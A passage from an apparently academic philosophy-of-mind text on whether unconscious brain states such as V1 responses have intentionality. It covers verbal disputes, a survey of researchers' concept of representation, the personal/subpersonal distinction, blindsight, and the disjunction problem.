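Egan could reply that the causes exist whether or not anyone describes them, just as water was hot before there were thermometers. But she denies that any of these causes or correlations amounts to content, so on her view content, unlike temperature, would not exist without a gloss. She also explains why people use glosses by appealing to their interests and goals, and a goal seems to be a state with content. Fictionalists have the same difficulty if they extend their view to all mental states, since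 pretending is itself a mental activity.

### Comparison with the two-kinds view

Egan and Mendelovici both deny that the states of early vision have intentionality of their own, and both think that vision science can do without it. But Mendelovici thinks that a state that tracks something is a tracking representation regardless of what anyone wants to explain, whereas Egan thinks that the explanation partly determines which tracking relation matters, and so which content the state has.

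They disagree more deeply about whether consciousness could settle what a state represents. Horgan and Graham suggested in 2012 that it might, even for unconscious states. On their proposal, the contents of conscious states are fixed, and only one assignment of contents to all the other states fits them and makes the whole system rationally coherent. Egan doubts that the contents of conscious states would be enough to determine the rest, and says that scientists do not ascribe content this way. Randy Gallistel concluded that a desert ant represents its position by looking at where the ant went and what mistakes it made, regardless of whether it was conscious. This is strong evidence about how scientists ascribe content, but Horgan and Graham could answer that they were explaining what makes an ascription true, not how anyone discovers it.

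Egan earlier allowed that conscious states may have intrinsic intentionality, though she expected science to explain it in other terms. Mendelovici could accept nearly everything Egan said about early vision at that time and add that the real intentionality is in consciousness.

The book leaves less room for this combination. It defends a version of adverbialism, on which seeing something red is a way of sensing rather than a relation to a red thing or to a content. The person has the kind of experience that people typically have when faced with something red. Kriegel also denies that representing something is a relation to it, but he thinks that an experience can still be about something. Orlandi notes that Egan's description leaves open what the typical experience consists in, and a phenomenal intentionality theorist could say that it consists in presenting redness to someone.

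Mendelovici can therefore say who supplies the gloss, which Egan cannot. She too thinks that the content of an idle belief is relative to whoever ascribes it. But on her view the ascriber's conscious thoughts have their content without anyone ascribing it to them, so no further interpreter is needed. This commits her to the claim that consciousness gives those thoughts their content, which is the kind of claim Egan hoped to do without.

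## Is the disagreement only about words?

Mendelovici, Shea and Egan could all accept the same description of a neuron in V1. It adds and squares its inputs, responds most strongly to a certain disparity, and affects how far away things look. They disagree about whether the neuron is therefore about anything, and someone who cares only about vision might wonder why the answer matters. Perhaps it doesn't, and the three philosophers are merely using words differently. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that when a dispute is merely verbal, we should declare it over.

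In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who see that the answer depends on which meaning is used have nothing left to argue about.

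### Banning the word

To apply the test, the parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms. They then look for a sentence from the original dispute that they still disagree about. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead reasonable people to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it. If the parties cannot find one, the dispute is probably verbal. For example, two astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may find that they disagree only about how to use the word "planet".

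People in a dispute can also use a separate term for each meaning of the disputed word. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If the philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a real dispute. If they agree about the value of each kind of freedom and everything that follows from it, they disagree only about which kind to call "freedom".

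The test has limits. The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others, so we have to apply the test to particular people. A few concepts may also be so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in other terms. If a Kantian and a consequentialist give up "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer say what they disagree about, but they may still disagree. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. He thinks consciousness may be one and mentions that other philosophers might add intentional states. But he warns that people can rarely use this defence, and it would be too easy to rescue any dispute by calling its central word bedrock.

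### Two words for the V1 neuron

We can replace "represents" in the sentence "This neuron represents a disparity of 6.9 degrees" with either of two new words. A state T-represents something if it is a tracking representation of that thing. A state I-represents something if it has the feature people notice in themselves when they notice that an experience is of a cup. We can split "intentionality" in the same way.

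Almost everyone agrees that the neuron T-represents a disparity, or perhaps a depth. Mendelovici denies that it I-represents anything. Dretske thinks that conscious experience is itself a kind of tracking, so he could say that the neuron has the same feature as the experience, although nobody can notice it there. Mendelovici and Dretske can therefore still disagree after giving up the old words.

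They might disagree about whether T-representing and I-representing belong to the same natural kind. Members of a natural kind share something that explains why they are alike, so scientists can learn about the rest by studying some of them. Ice and liquid water belong to one kind, but "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Suppose vision scientists worked out how a state in V1 can be right or wrong, and the same account explained how a conscious experience of a cup can be right or wrong. That would be a good reason to put the two in one kind. Mendelovici's definition of intentionality applies to whatever has the feature found in her conscious samples, so the shared account would also be a reason to say that V1 states have intentionality.

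If there were two kinds, though, many naturalists would still say that V1 neurons represent things, because they had only ever meant the kind that vision scientists study. This part of the dispute would be verbal. Chalmers gives a similar example from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator can accept what biologists say about whales and still call them fish. V1 states and experiences might also be alike in only some ways. Both might go wrong for the same reasons, even though only the experiences feel like anything. Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to be associated with several interesting properties, each suited to a different role.

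The disagreement about whether conscious content is itself a form of tracking is harder to dismiss as verbal. Even without the disputed words, we can ask whether the right sort of tracking is enough for a blue cup to be present to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes representationalists, including Dretske, as holding that conscious states are intentional states, perhaps ones that meet certain further conditions. If tracking makes those states intentional, V1 states could be intentional too but fail to meet the further conditions. Consciousness-first philosophers would then lose their main reason for denying that V1 states are intentional.

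Some philosophers will doubt that this question is substantive. Daniel Dennett, as Chalmers reads him, argues that once we know everything about what a creature can discriminate and report, further questions about its consciousness are empty. A follower of Dennett would therefore suspect that Dretske and Mendelovici are disagreeing only about words here too. Chalmers thinks there are further questions, but his test cannot settle his dispute with Dennett, because they disagree about whether consciousness is bedrock.

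Whether tracking fixes a determinate content is also a real question, because we can ask, without using the word "content", whether the neuron's causes and history single out one condition under which its firing is a mistake. But the answer would not resolve the disagreement between Shea and Mendelovici. Shea already accepts some indeterminacy in his robot and still says that its registers represent things. Mendelovici would deny that the neuron has intentionality even if tracking singled out exactly one condition, because she thinks that tracking cannot make anything present to anyone. Determinacy matters more to philosophers who argue that only consciousness could make a thought be about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

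Chalmers often finds that a dispute about a word rests on a dispute about norms, as when people who argue about free will disagree about responsibility. Perhaps only I-representing makes a thinker answerable to reasons. We can criticise someone for believing on poor evidence that a cup is within reach, but we don't criticise a V1 neuron for responding to a false match.

Some norms seem to apply to the brain's processing. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks 2025), a podcast discussion, Egan says that neuroscientists have to show how the outputs of a process make rational sense given its inputs, whereas scientists who study digestion do not. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that some researchers assess individual steps in the brain's processing by comparing them with the best use of the evidence. Egan replies that judging how well a process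 works differs from judging whether a state is accurate.

Norms of reasoning therefore do not clearly support either side. They also apply to beliefs at times when Mendelovici denies that those beliefs have intentionality. If a parent believes all day, against good evidence, that their daughter needs picking up at three, we can criticise the parent even while they are thinking about something else. Moral norms do not support her view either. Both sides can accept that it is wrong to hurt an animal because the animal can feel pain, without agreeing about what V1 neurons represent.

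### Can a definition settle it?

Each side suspects the other of settling the question by how it defines intentionality. Mendelovici starts from examples of conscious states, while the naturalist starts from whatever cognitive scientists posit as representations.

Neither definition settles whether the feature that people notice in experience is the property that scientists posit. Mendelovici's definition makes it obvious that an experience of a cup has intentionality, but leaves open whether a V1 state has it. The naturalist's definition makes it nearly obvious that a V1 state has intentionality, but leaves open whether this is what people notice in the experience. It would be a mistake to argue that V1 states lack intentionality because nobody can introspect them, or that conscious thoughts must get theirs from tracking because neuroscientists have found representations in the brain.

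Chalmers thinks that once people agree about everything else, the claim that just one of these properties is *really* intentionality can only concern how they use a word. Ruth Millikan, for example, says that her theory describes what meaning is and does not analyse the concept of meaning. Chalmers advises theorists who say this to claim instead that the property they describe can explain much of what people wanted meaning to explain. Millikan would then not have to worry about whether a creature created by chance in a swamp could mean anything by its words. Mendelovici could take similar advice and say that tracking does not explain what people find in their own experiences, whatever we call it.

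The naturalist's definition has a difficulty of its own, because it relies on scientists having a fairly definite idea of what a representation is.

### What researchers mean by "representation"

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tried to find out whether they do. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, though university servers blocked many of them, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people. They then excluded anyone who was not at least a graduate student, could not say what the study was about, or gave the same answer throughout. They analysed only the responses of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and their reported statistics suggest that about 520 people remained.

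Participants read four short stories, in random order, about experiments that recorded the brain's response to pictures of things such as faces and houses. After each story they rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that the brain activity represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, carries information about it, responds to it, and processes it. In three of the stories, Favela and Machery varied one detail between participants. They counted a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.005.

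| Detail that varied | Effect on the ratings as a whole | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron responds, or a whole brain area | No significant effect (p = 0.06) | None found |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses too | More agreement when it responds only to faces (p < 0.001) | Significant for psychologists (p < 0.001) but not for neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
| The area merely responds, or is also part of a larger network | Very small and only suggestive (p = 0.009) | None found |

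The choice of description mattered much more than any of these details. Neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the brain responds to the stimulus, processes it and carries information about it. Their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree" on whether the brain activity represents the stimulus, is about it or identifies it. Individual answers clustered around that average rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations.

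In the remaining story, a brain area that responds to faces also responds once to a house. Favela and Machery expected scientists to call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to. Philosophers were somewhat more willing. Favela and Machery suggest that researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it. They tentatively conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise. In their earlier preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), they were harsher, writing that researchers appear to use the concept in unclear and confused ways.

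If this is right, the claim that unconscious states have intentionality gets less support from scientific practice than philosophers often assume. But the evidence is limited. Participants who chose "neither agree nor disagree" may have thought the story gave too little information, and Shea would also want to know how the rest of the brain uses a response before saying what it represents. The version with the larger network included some of this information, though perhaps not enough. A single response to a house could also be noise. Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, calls the conclusion premature because it assumes that the concept is only useful if it clearly sorts brain activity into representational and non-representational. A vision researcher can use the idea of representing disparity to design a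 good experiment without a rule for deciding which neurons represent nothing.

### Does an unclear word harm the science?

Favela and Machery have since considered reforming the concept, eliminating it, or accepting that its looseness is useful. In the podcast, Favela says that he would get rid of the word. Machery has come to think that loose concepts help ideas move between fields. They compare "representation" to "gene", which may let molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other because neither group insists on a strict definition.

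Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that the loose use of "representation" is unavoidable for now. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say these neurons represent light, not pressure, because light is what matters for explaining sight. For most of the brain, however, scientists do not yet know which neural properties will explain perception or memory, so they cannot say exactly what should count as a representation. This is a good reason not to impose a definition, but it does not show that the current uses of the word are all about the same thing.

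The neuroscientist John Krakauer is much less relaxed about the imprecision. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls tolerating it "a sad fate" for such an important concept. In Middlebrooks's discussion, Krakauer says that people use representation in the rich sense when they call something to mind and work on it, as Antoni Gaudí did when he imagined how the Sagrada Família would look. Neuroscientists also use the word when they find that some neurons correlate with a stimulus. Krakauer thinks this makes them seem close to explaining the rich ability when they are not. He says they rarely speak this way about the stretch reflex in the spinal cord, but do so readily when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Machery notes that analysing the text of published papers could test this claim.

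Rosa Cao, a neuroscientist turned philosopher, agrees with most of this but would let researchers keep the word as long as they keep its senses apart. She worries about philosophers who read that neural representations exist and conclude that science has vindicated the kind people are aware of having. Egan shares this worry, though she finds talk of representation useful. She suspects that neuroscientists mean something causal or informational by it. Machery replies that the people he surveyed readily accepted causal descriptions but hesitated over "represents", so they do not seem to mean the same thing by both. That is a fair reply, but Krakauer thinks the survey may have prompted them to draw a distinction they ignore in their everyday work.

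None of this shows that the word "representation" has spoiled any research on stereo vision. Favela and Machery's best example of harm is a controversy about the motor areas that become active when people use certain concepts. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts, while others think it is incidental. Favela and Machery think the controversy is unlikely to end without a more precise idea of representation. But Chalmers's method helps here, because researchers can drop the word and test whether people understand "kick" less well when something disrupts the motor areas. The word does more serious harm in the argument that intentionality does not need consciousness because the brain is full of unconscious representations, since the premise is about T-representing and the conclusion is about I-representing.

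### Which parts are verbal?

Shea and Mendelovici could settle most of their disagreement about V1 by using two words. He makes no claim about the feature people find by introspection, and she can accept his account of how tracking explains success. Searle and Mendelovici disagree about whether a sleeping man's belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado has intentionality, but this disagreement also looks largely verbal. Both think the man has the belief because of what he is disposed to do when conscious. They differ over which disposition matters, but settling that would not tell them whether to call the belief intentional.

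Egan and Shea disagree about more than words. Even if they stopped using the word "content", they would still disagree about whether one of a neuron's many correlations stands out regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Mace and Roskies do, however, call part of Egan's position "just a verbal maneuver", because she excludes from the theory a practice that researchers rely on to find the vehicles of content.

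The test is less helpful with Papineau and Mendelovici. They disagree about whether an experience's felt character alone could make it wrong about the world, as Mendelovici thinks it does for a brain in a vat. But "wrong", "accurate" and "about" are so close in meaning to "represents" that banning them all might leave no way to state the disagreement. Perhaps the concept of representation is bedrock, or perhaps Mendelovici has not identified anything for the brain to be wrong about. When Papineau asks her what it would mean for the world to conform to an experience, he is in effect asking her to show that they really disagree.

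The dispute between Mendelovici and theorists like Dretske is substantive unless Dennett is right about consciousness. The two sides disagree about what makes a cup present to the person who sees it, and the answer affects whether a V1 state could have the same feature.

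## Persons, their parts, and what is conscious

Anyone who says that V1 states represent only in a lesser sense needs a boundary between them and the states that represent fully. Mendelovici draws it between conscious and unconscious states, whereas Kriegel draws it between the representations of whole people and those of their parts. The two boundaries coincide when someone looks at a blue cup, because the person consciously sees the cup while a part of their brain unconsciously compares disparities. But a belief that someone holds without currently thinking about it belongs to the whole person and is not conscious, so it represents fully by Kriegel's boundary but not by Mendelovici's.

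### Four versions of the distinction

Dennett introduced the distinction between the personal and sub-personal levels in *Content and Consciousness* in 1969. Suppose someone touches a hot stove and pulls their hand away. We can say that it hurt, that they knew where it hurt, and that this is why they moved. Dennett thought there was then nothing more to say about the person, and that any further explanation had to come from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Pain is conscious, but he also put needs, desires and beliefs at the personal level, and people have many of these without thinking about them.

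In *Personal and Sub-personal*, Hornsby (2000) defends this early version and ties it to reasons. If someone gets on a bus because they think it goes to Westminster, that thought shows why getting on was a sensible thing to do. A description of their neurons would explain how their legs moved, but would not show this. Hornsby denies that this is just a difference between wholes and parts. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but neither the gas nor the molecules have reasons. She thinks nothing similar will explain a person's reasons at a lower level. John McDowell also holds that personal explanations show people's thoughts and actions to be roughly as they rationally ought to be.

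Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, contrasts two kinds of explanation that are also used outside psychology. We can explain why a window broke by saying that someone threw a stone, or explain why it shattered in a particular way by describing the structure of the glass. Everyday explanations of what people do are of the first kind, because they cite earlier events, such as the person's coming to want something. Subpersonal explanations are of the second kind. They break an ability such as depth perception into simpler abilities that belong to parts of the person, and repeat this until the parts are simple enough for a biologist to explain without psychological terms. A scientist can therefore say that part of the brain judges depth without supposing that it contains a small intelligent person who does the judging.

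Drayson argues that a distinction between personal and subpersonal explanations does not by itself imply a distinction between personal and subpersonal states. Fodor and William Lycan, for example, identify a person's belief with a computational or functional state inside that person. On their view, the same state can appear in both kinds of explanation, so it is neither a personal state nor a subpersonal one. Drayson also thinks it is a misinterpretation to equate "personal" with "conscious". Psychoanalysts explain people's behaviour by appeal to unconscious desires, but these desires still belong to a person and explain behaviour in much the way that ordinary desires do.

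Drayson thinks philosophers who speak of subpersonal states usually mean what Stephen Stich called subdoxastic states. These are isolated from the rest of the mind, so people have no conscious access to them and cannot use their information in reasoning or speech. She thinks Kriegel is using Stich's distinction when he calls the dorsal stream's representations subpersonal. If she is right, Kriegel's boundary has less to do with people and their parts than with how well a state is connected to the rest of the person's thinking.

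Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, objects that many subpersonal explanations cite earlier events. Some linguists, for instance, describe a sequence of processes in separate systems of a listener's mind to explain how the listener works out what a speaker meant. Dänzer proposes to classify statements by their subject matter instead. A statement is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about their parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement. "Paul believes that snow is white" is therefore personal. Some functionalists think that it is really about Paul's internal organisation, but even if they are right, someone could fully understand the statement without realising this.

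This version is deliberately neutral about how the mind works, so everyone in the debate can use it. But it also makes "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" a subpersonal statement, which Dänzer accepts. So classifying a statement about V1 as subpersonal in this sense cannot show that V1 states lack intentionality.

### Rupert's case for dropping it

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert would give up the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels. He lists twelve features that philosophers have taken to mark the personal level, including being conscious, belonging to a whole organism, and making an action rational. Even if some states have these features and others lack them, he sees no reason to infer two levels, just as the many differences between statues and train cars don't imply a statue level of reality.

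Rupert's main argument is about how cognitive scientists build models. They start from data about what people do, such as how quickly they respond in an experiment, and use whatever helps explain it. Rupert expects the best models to include conscious states, beliefs and desires alongside mechanisms that nobody can introspect. As far as he can see, sorting these into levels adds nothing to the explanation. For example, on one theory of consciousness, a "global workspace" broadcasts information to many systems in the brain. The workspace and the systems that supply it belong to the same model, and differ in how widely their information travels.

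Rupert mainly wants to stop philosophers from dismissing scientific results, such as those about perception, as merely subpersonal. He makes a good case that they have to show why a result is irrelevant and cannot just assign it to another level. His argument does little to weaken Mendelovici's position, though it is a more serious problem for philosophers who rely on a separate personal level. Rupert allows that there may well be conscious states, and that states in the same model can differ in important ways, as solids differ from gases. Mendelovici can say that having intentionality is one of those differences.

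### Four combinations

If we set levels aside, we can still ask whether any given state belongs to the person or to a part of the person, and whether that state is conscious.

| | Conscious | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the person | Seeing a blue cup | Believing that grass is green while thinking about lunch |
| Belongs to a part | No agreed example | A rejected match in V1 |

Beliefs provide the clearest examples of states that are personal but unconscious. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Drayson reports in *The fragmented mind* that Lewis explained this by saying his beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. All three beliefs belonged to Lewis, rather than to some part of his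 brain, even when he was not thinking about them. Galen Strawson would reject such examples, because he denies that idle beliefs are mental states.

It is less clear who or what has the information about disparity. Drayson points out that vision scientists sometimes explain how a child sees depth by saying that the child has information about retinal disparity, although the child has no concept of it. They could equally say that the child's visual system has the information. The neurons do the same thing under either description. We could say that the child has the information only if the child can reason with it, but that would be a test of reasoning, and whether the child or a part has the information would then depend on how it is used. Whether a state feels like anything to someone does not seem to depend on how we describe it.

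### Can a part be conscious?

If Fodor or Lycan is right, a person's experience of depth could be a state of their visual system, which would make it an easy example of a conscious state that belongs to a part as well as to the person. A more interesting example would be an experience in the visual system that the person has no access to.

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block discusses a patient, G.K., who can identify a single object on either side of him. When there are objects on both sides, he identifies only the one on the right and says he cannot see the other. But if the object on the left is a face, an area of his brain that normally responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. G.K. may have an experience of a face that he does not know about, or activity in that area may not be enough for an experience.

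Studying people who can report seeing a face will not by itself show whether the experience requires the brain activity that makes reporting possible. Their brain activity includes that part, so scientists would already have to know whether the experience requires it to interpret what they find. Block thinks they can escape this circle by looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including evidence about the brain.

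Some of his evidence comes from George Sperling, who in 1960 showed people grids of letters and numbers, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but they could name only about four. When Sperling played a tone just after the grid disappeared to tell them which row to report, they could name all or almost all of the characters in whichever row he chose. Since they did not know in advance which row that would be, they must have kept information about nearly the whole grid for a moment.

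Block concludes that people experience nearly all the characters in detail, and that the limit of about four comes from working memory, which holds information for immediate use. On this view, people experience more than they can access. The experiment does not establish this, because people might consciously see only that the grid is full of characters, while the details remain unconscious until the tone directs attention to one row. Block's account fits better with what people say they see, but they might say the same if they had consciously seen only that the grid was full.

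Even if Block is right, the experience of the grid belongs to the person looking at it. His evidence supports consciousness without access, not consciousness in a part of the person. He does not claim to have shown that G.K. sees a face, or that the inaccessible states of early vision are conscious.

Block's argument removes one reason for thinking that V1 is not conscious. Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that V1 activity is not part of what underlies visual experience, because V1 does not send signals directly to the frontal cortex, where the brain uses information to reason and make decisions. This assumes that an experience must be available for reasoning and decision-making, which is doubtful if we can experience more than we can access. But V1 activity might still have nothing to do with experience, and nobody has found a clear example of a conscious state that belongs only to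 a part of a person.

### Blindsight

Damage to V1 can leave people blind in part of their visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that such patients can locate things there. The patients insisted that they saw nothing there, but they could point to a stimulus when asked to guess where it was. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this ability blindsight.

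Weiskrantz's best-known patient was DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how DB had to guess where a light had flashed and move his eyes there. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position, but when he reached for it with a finger, the correspondence was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

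If DB had no visual experience of these things, this looks like unconscious perception by a person. He was trying to do what the experimenters asked, and it would be odd to say that only a part of him was pointing. Other experiments are less clear. In 2006, Jiang and colleagues used rapidly changing images shown to one eye to keep people from seeing nude pictures shown to the other. People's attention still seemed to shift towards or away from the nudes in line with their sexual preferences. Ian Phillips has argued that such shifts may be too much like reflexes to count as something the person does.

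The bigger question about DB is whether he really had no experience. Patients may have a faint experience and be very reluctant to call it seeing. Suppose that a patient's visual system produces a certain amount of evidence for a flash, which averages 0 when there is no flash and 1 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The patient says "I saw it" only when the evidence is above 2.5. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, the patient reports

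1 − Φ(2.5 − 1) ≈ 7%

of the flashes. Now suppose there are two intervals, only one of which contains a flash, and the patient has to choose between them. A patient who picks the interval with more evidence will be right

Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76%

of the time. So someone could deny seeing 93 per cent of the flashes and still choose correctly about three times out of four. With a threshold of 0.5 the patient would report about 69 per cent of them, and would be no better at choosing.

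The evidence in this example need not be conscious, so the calculation does not show that patients have experiences. But it shows that good guesses together with denials are weak evidence that they have none. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* raises the same worry about people with healthy brains who seem to show blindsight when researchers disrupt their early visual cortex with magnetic pulses. The wording of the question also matters, since *The nature of blindsight* reports that some patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of a signal than when asked whether they "see" it.

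Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, studied a patient, GR, who showed the usual signs of blindsight in two experiments, but a third suggested that she had conscious but severely degraded vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight: Different Measures Tell a Different Story*, tested another patient, SL, who had lost all of V1 on the left side. She judged the orientation, colour, contrast and motion of things in her blind field and reported her experience. One of the measures was a scale that lets people report degrees of awareness rather than simply whether they saw something.

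Blindsight is so rare that researchers usually study one patient at a time, and findings about one patient, GR, may not hold for another, DB. Still, these findings make it risky to treat blindsight as a clear case of perception without experience. Idle beliefs are a better example of something personal but unconscious.

### The absent-minded driver

David Armstrong made another example famous among philosophers. Someone who has been driving for a long time suddenly "comes to" and realises they have no idea what happened over the last few miles. They must have perceived the road, since they stayed on it and took the bends. Unlike DB, they have no brain damage, and nobody asked them at the time whether they could see anything.

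The driver's later report is poor evidence that they had no conscious experience of the road. They may have seen it consciously and forgotten it almost at once, or had the experience without noticing it. Block thinks the second is possible in general, and that a mouse, for example, can be conscious of some cheese without thinking about its own visual sensations. But David Rosenthal holds that a state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about being in it, so on his theory the driver's perception was unconscious if no such thought occurred.

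The theories of intentionality give different verdicts on the driver, and on a blindsight patient who really has no experience of the stimulus:

| | Driver | Blindsight without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mendelovici | Probably has a conscious perception, and so intentionality | Has at most a tracking representation |
| Searle | Has intentionality, because the perception could become conscious | Has intentionality if the damage only blocks consciousness |
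| Kriegel | Has intentionality, either from experience or from an ideal interpreter | Has intentionality from an ideal interpreter |
| Coleman | Has intentionality if the right mental qualities are present, even if the driver is not conscious of them | The same |
| Shea | Represents the road if the right correlations explain the steering | Represents the light if the right correlations explain the pointing |
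| Egan | Has a content that depends on what the scientist wants to explain | The same |

The two cases therefore do not show which theory is right. If no experience remained in blindsight, Mendelovici would have to change her verdict on it, but she could keep her theory. Shea would not even have to change his verdict. Blindsight can show how much a person could do with tracking alone. If DB had no experience, he could deliberately point at a light using a state that, on Mendelovici's view, was not about the light.

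### Directed organisms and states that represent

We could also separate intentionality from representation without mentioning consciousness. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that the most basic kind of intentionality is an attitude that a whole organism expresses in its behaviour. On their view, an animal can be directed at a piece of food without any state that represents the food as being there. They think that states with contents that can be correct or incorrect come only with language and culture.

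A less radical version keeps unconscious representations. It assigns intentionality to organisms and representation to their states, because the animal seeks the food, while a state of its brain represents where the food is. Simple creatures might have intentionality without representations, but they could be directed only at things that exist. A creature with the right kind of brain could also think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. On this version, a V1 state can represent a depth but is not the kind of thing that could have intentionality.

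Like the two-kinds view, this proposal separates representation from intentionality, but it draws the boundary between organisms and their states. A conscious experience of a cup is a state, so it too would represent without having intentionality. DB would be directed at the light when he pointed to it, even with no experience at all. The proposal doesn't treat representation as a lesser form of intentionality, since representation lets creatures think about things that are not there. It is a useful reminder that people and states may be "about" things in different senses. But a defender of Mendelovici's view can accept this and still ask whether a state in V1 has what a conscious experience has.

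### Which boundary matters?

The main arguments for a lesser notion are about consciousness. Mendelovici argues that tracking does not make anything present to anyone, and neither does a belief that nobody is thinking about. Kriegel speaks of personal representation, but his point about first-hand knowledge also applies best to conscious thoughts. People can usually find out whether they believe that grass is green by asking themselves, but then they are consciously thinking about it. The argument about rabbits and their undetached parts also relies on what it is like to think a thought. None of these arguments gives a reason to treat a state differently just because it belongs to a part of a person.

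Anyone who accepts them should therefore put the boundary where Mendelovici does, and accept that it divides a person's own mental states. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, when he was not thinking about them, would then be on the same side as a rejected match in V1. Philosophers who find this hard to believe may prefer a borrowed-content view. Others may prefer Hornsby's boundary, because Lewis could reason from his beliefs and nobody can reason from a rejected match. But if the difference is that people cannot reason from V1 states, a theory of how people reason could explain it without mentioning experience.

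## Misrepresentation and the origin of genuine content

A rejected match in V1 looks like a mistake, even though it is a state of only part of a person and nobody is conscious of it. If it is a mistake, it must have content, because a state can't be wrong without being about something. Many naturalists have therefore tried to show how a physical state could be wrong, hoping that this would also explain how it gets its content.

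Correlation alone does not explain misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. If she turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant that she did. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she does. Thoughts can be false, as sentences can, so a tracking theorist has to explain how a state that correlates with something can misrepresent it.

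### Horses and cows at night

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Suppose that horses reliably cause a certain state in an animal, and so do cows at night. The theory then implies that the state means "horse or cow at night", so the animal is right whichever one causes it. But we would like to say that the state means "horse" and that the animal makes a mistake when a cow sets it off. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the state a disjunctive content, "this or that". Banning disjunctive contents would not solve the problem, since someone might have a concept that means "mouse or rat".

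We can put numbers on the problem. Suppose that in 100 episodes the animal meets a horse 60 times, a cow at night 15 times and neither 25 times. The state fires for every horse and every such cow, and at no other time, so it fires 75 times. The information it shares with a condition C is

I(S; C) = H(S) − H(S | C)

where H(S) is our uncertainty about whether the state fires, and H(S | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether C holds. For something that happens with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

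h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The state fires with probability 0.75, so H(S) = h(0.75), which is about 0.81 bits. If we know whether there is a horse or a cow at night, we know whether the state fires. No uncertainty remains, so the state shares all 0.81 bits with "horse or cow at night". If we know only whether there is a horse, we are still uncertain in the 40 episodes without one, because the state fires in 15 of them. The information shared with "horse" is therefore

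0.81 − 0.4 × h(15/40) ≈ 0.81 − 0.38 = 0.43 bits

If the state means "horse", 15 of its 75 firings are errors. If it means "horse or cow at night", none are, and the state shares almost twice as much information with what it represents. Anyone who chose contents by maximizing information could remove every error by adding whatever caused it to the content.

### Dretske on learning and function

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identifies the information in a signal with the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. By his standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a state indicates C only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C when the state occurs is 1. When our animal's state fires, the probability of a horse is 60/75, or 0.8, so the state does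 not indicate horses. It indicates only that there is a horse or a cow at night.

In 1981 Dretske suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period. The state represents whatever causes it, or would cause it, in that period, and anything else that triggers it later produces an error. Suppose an animal learns only by day, when it meets no cows and the state responds to every horse and nothing else. If a cow triggers the state on a later night, that seems to be an error. But a cow at night would also have triggered the state during the learning period if the animal had met one, so the content is still "horse or cow at night". Fodor raised this objection in 1987. Dropping "or would cause it" does not help much, because in a learning period without cows the state's responses fit "horse or cow at night" as well as they fit "horse".

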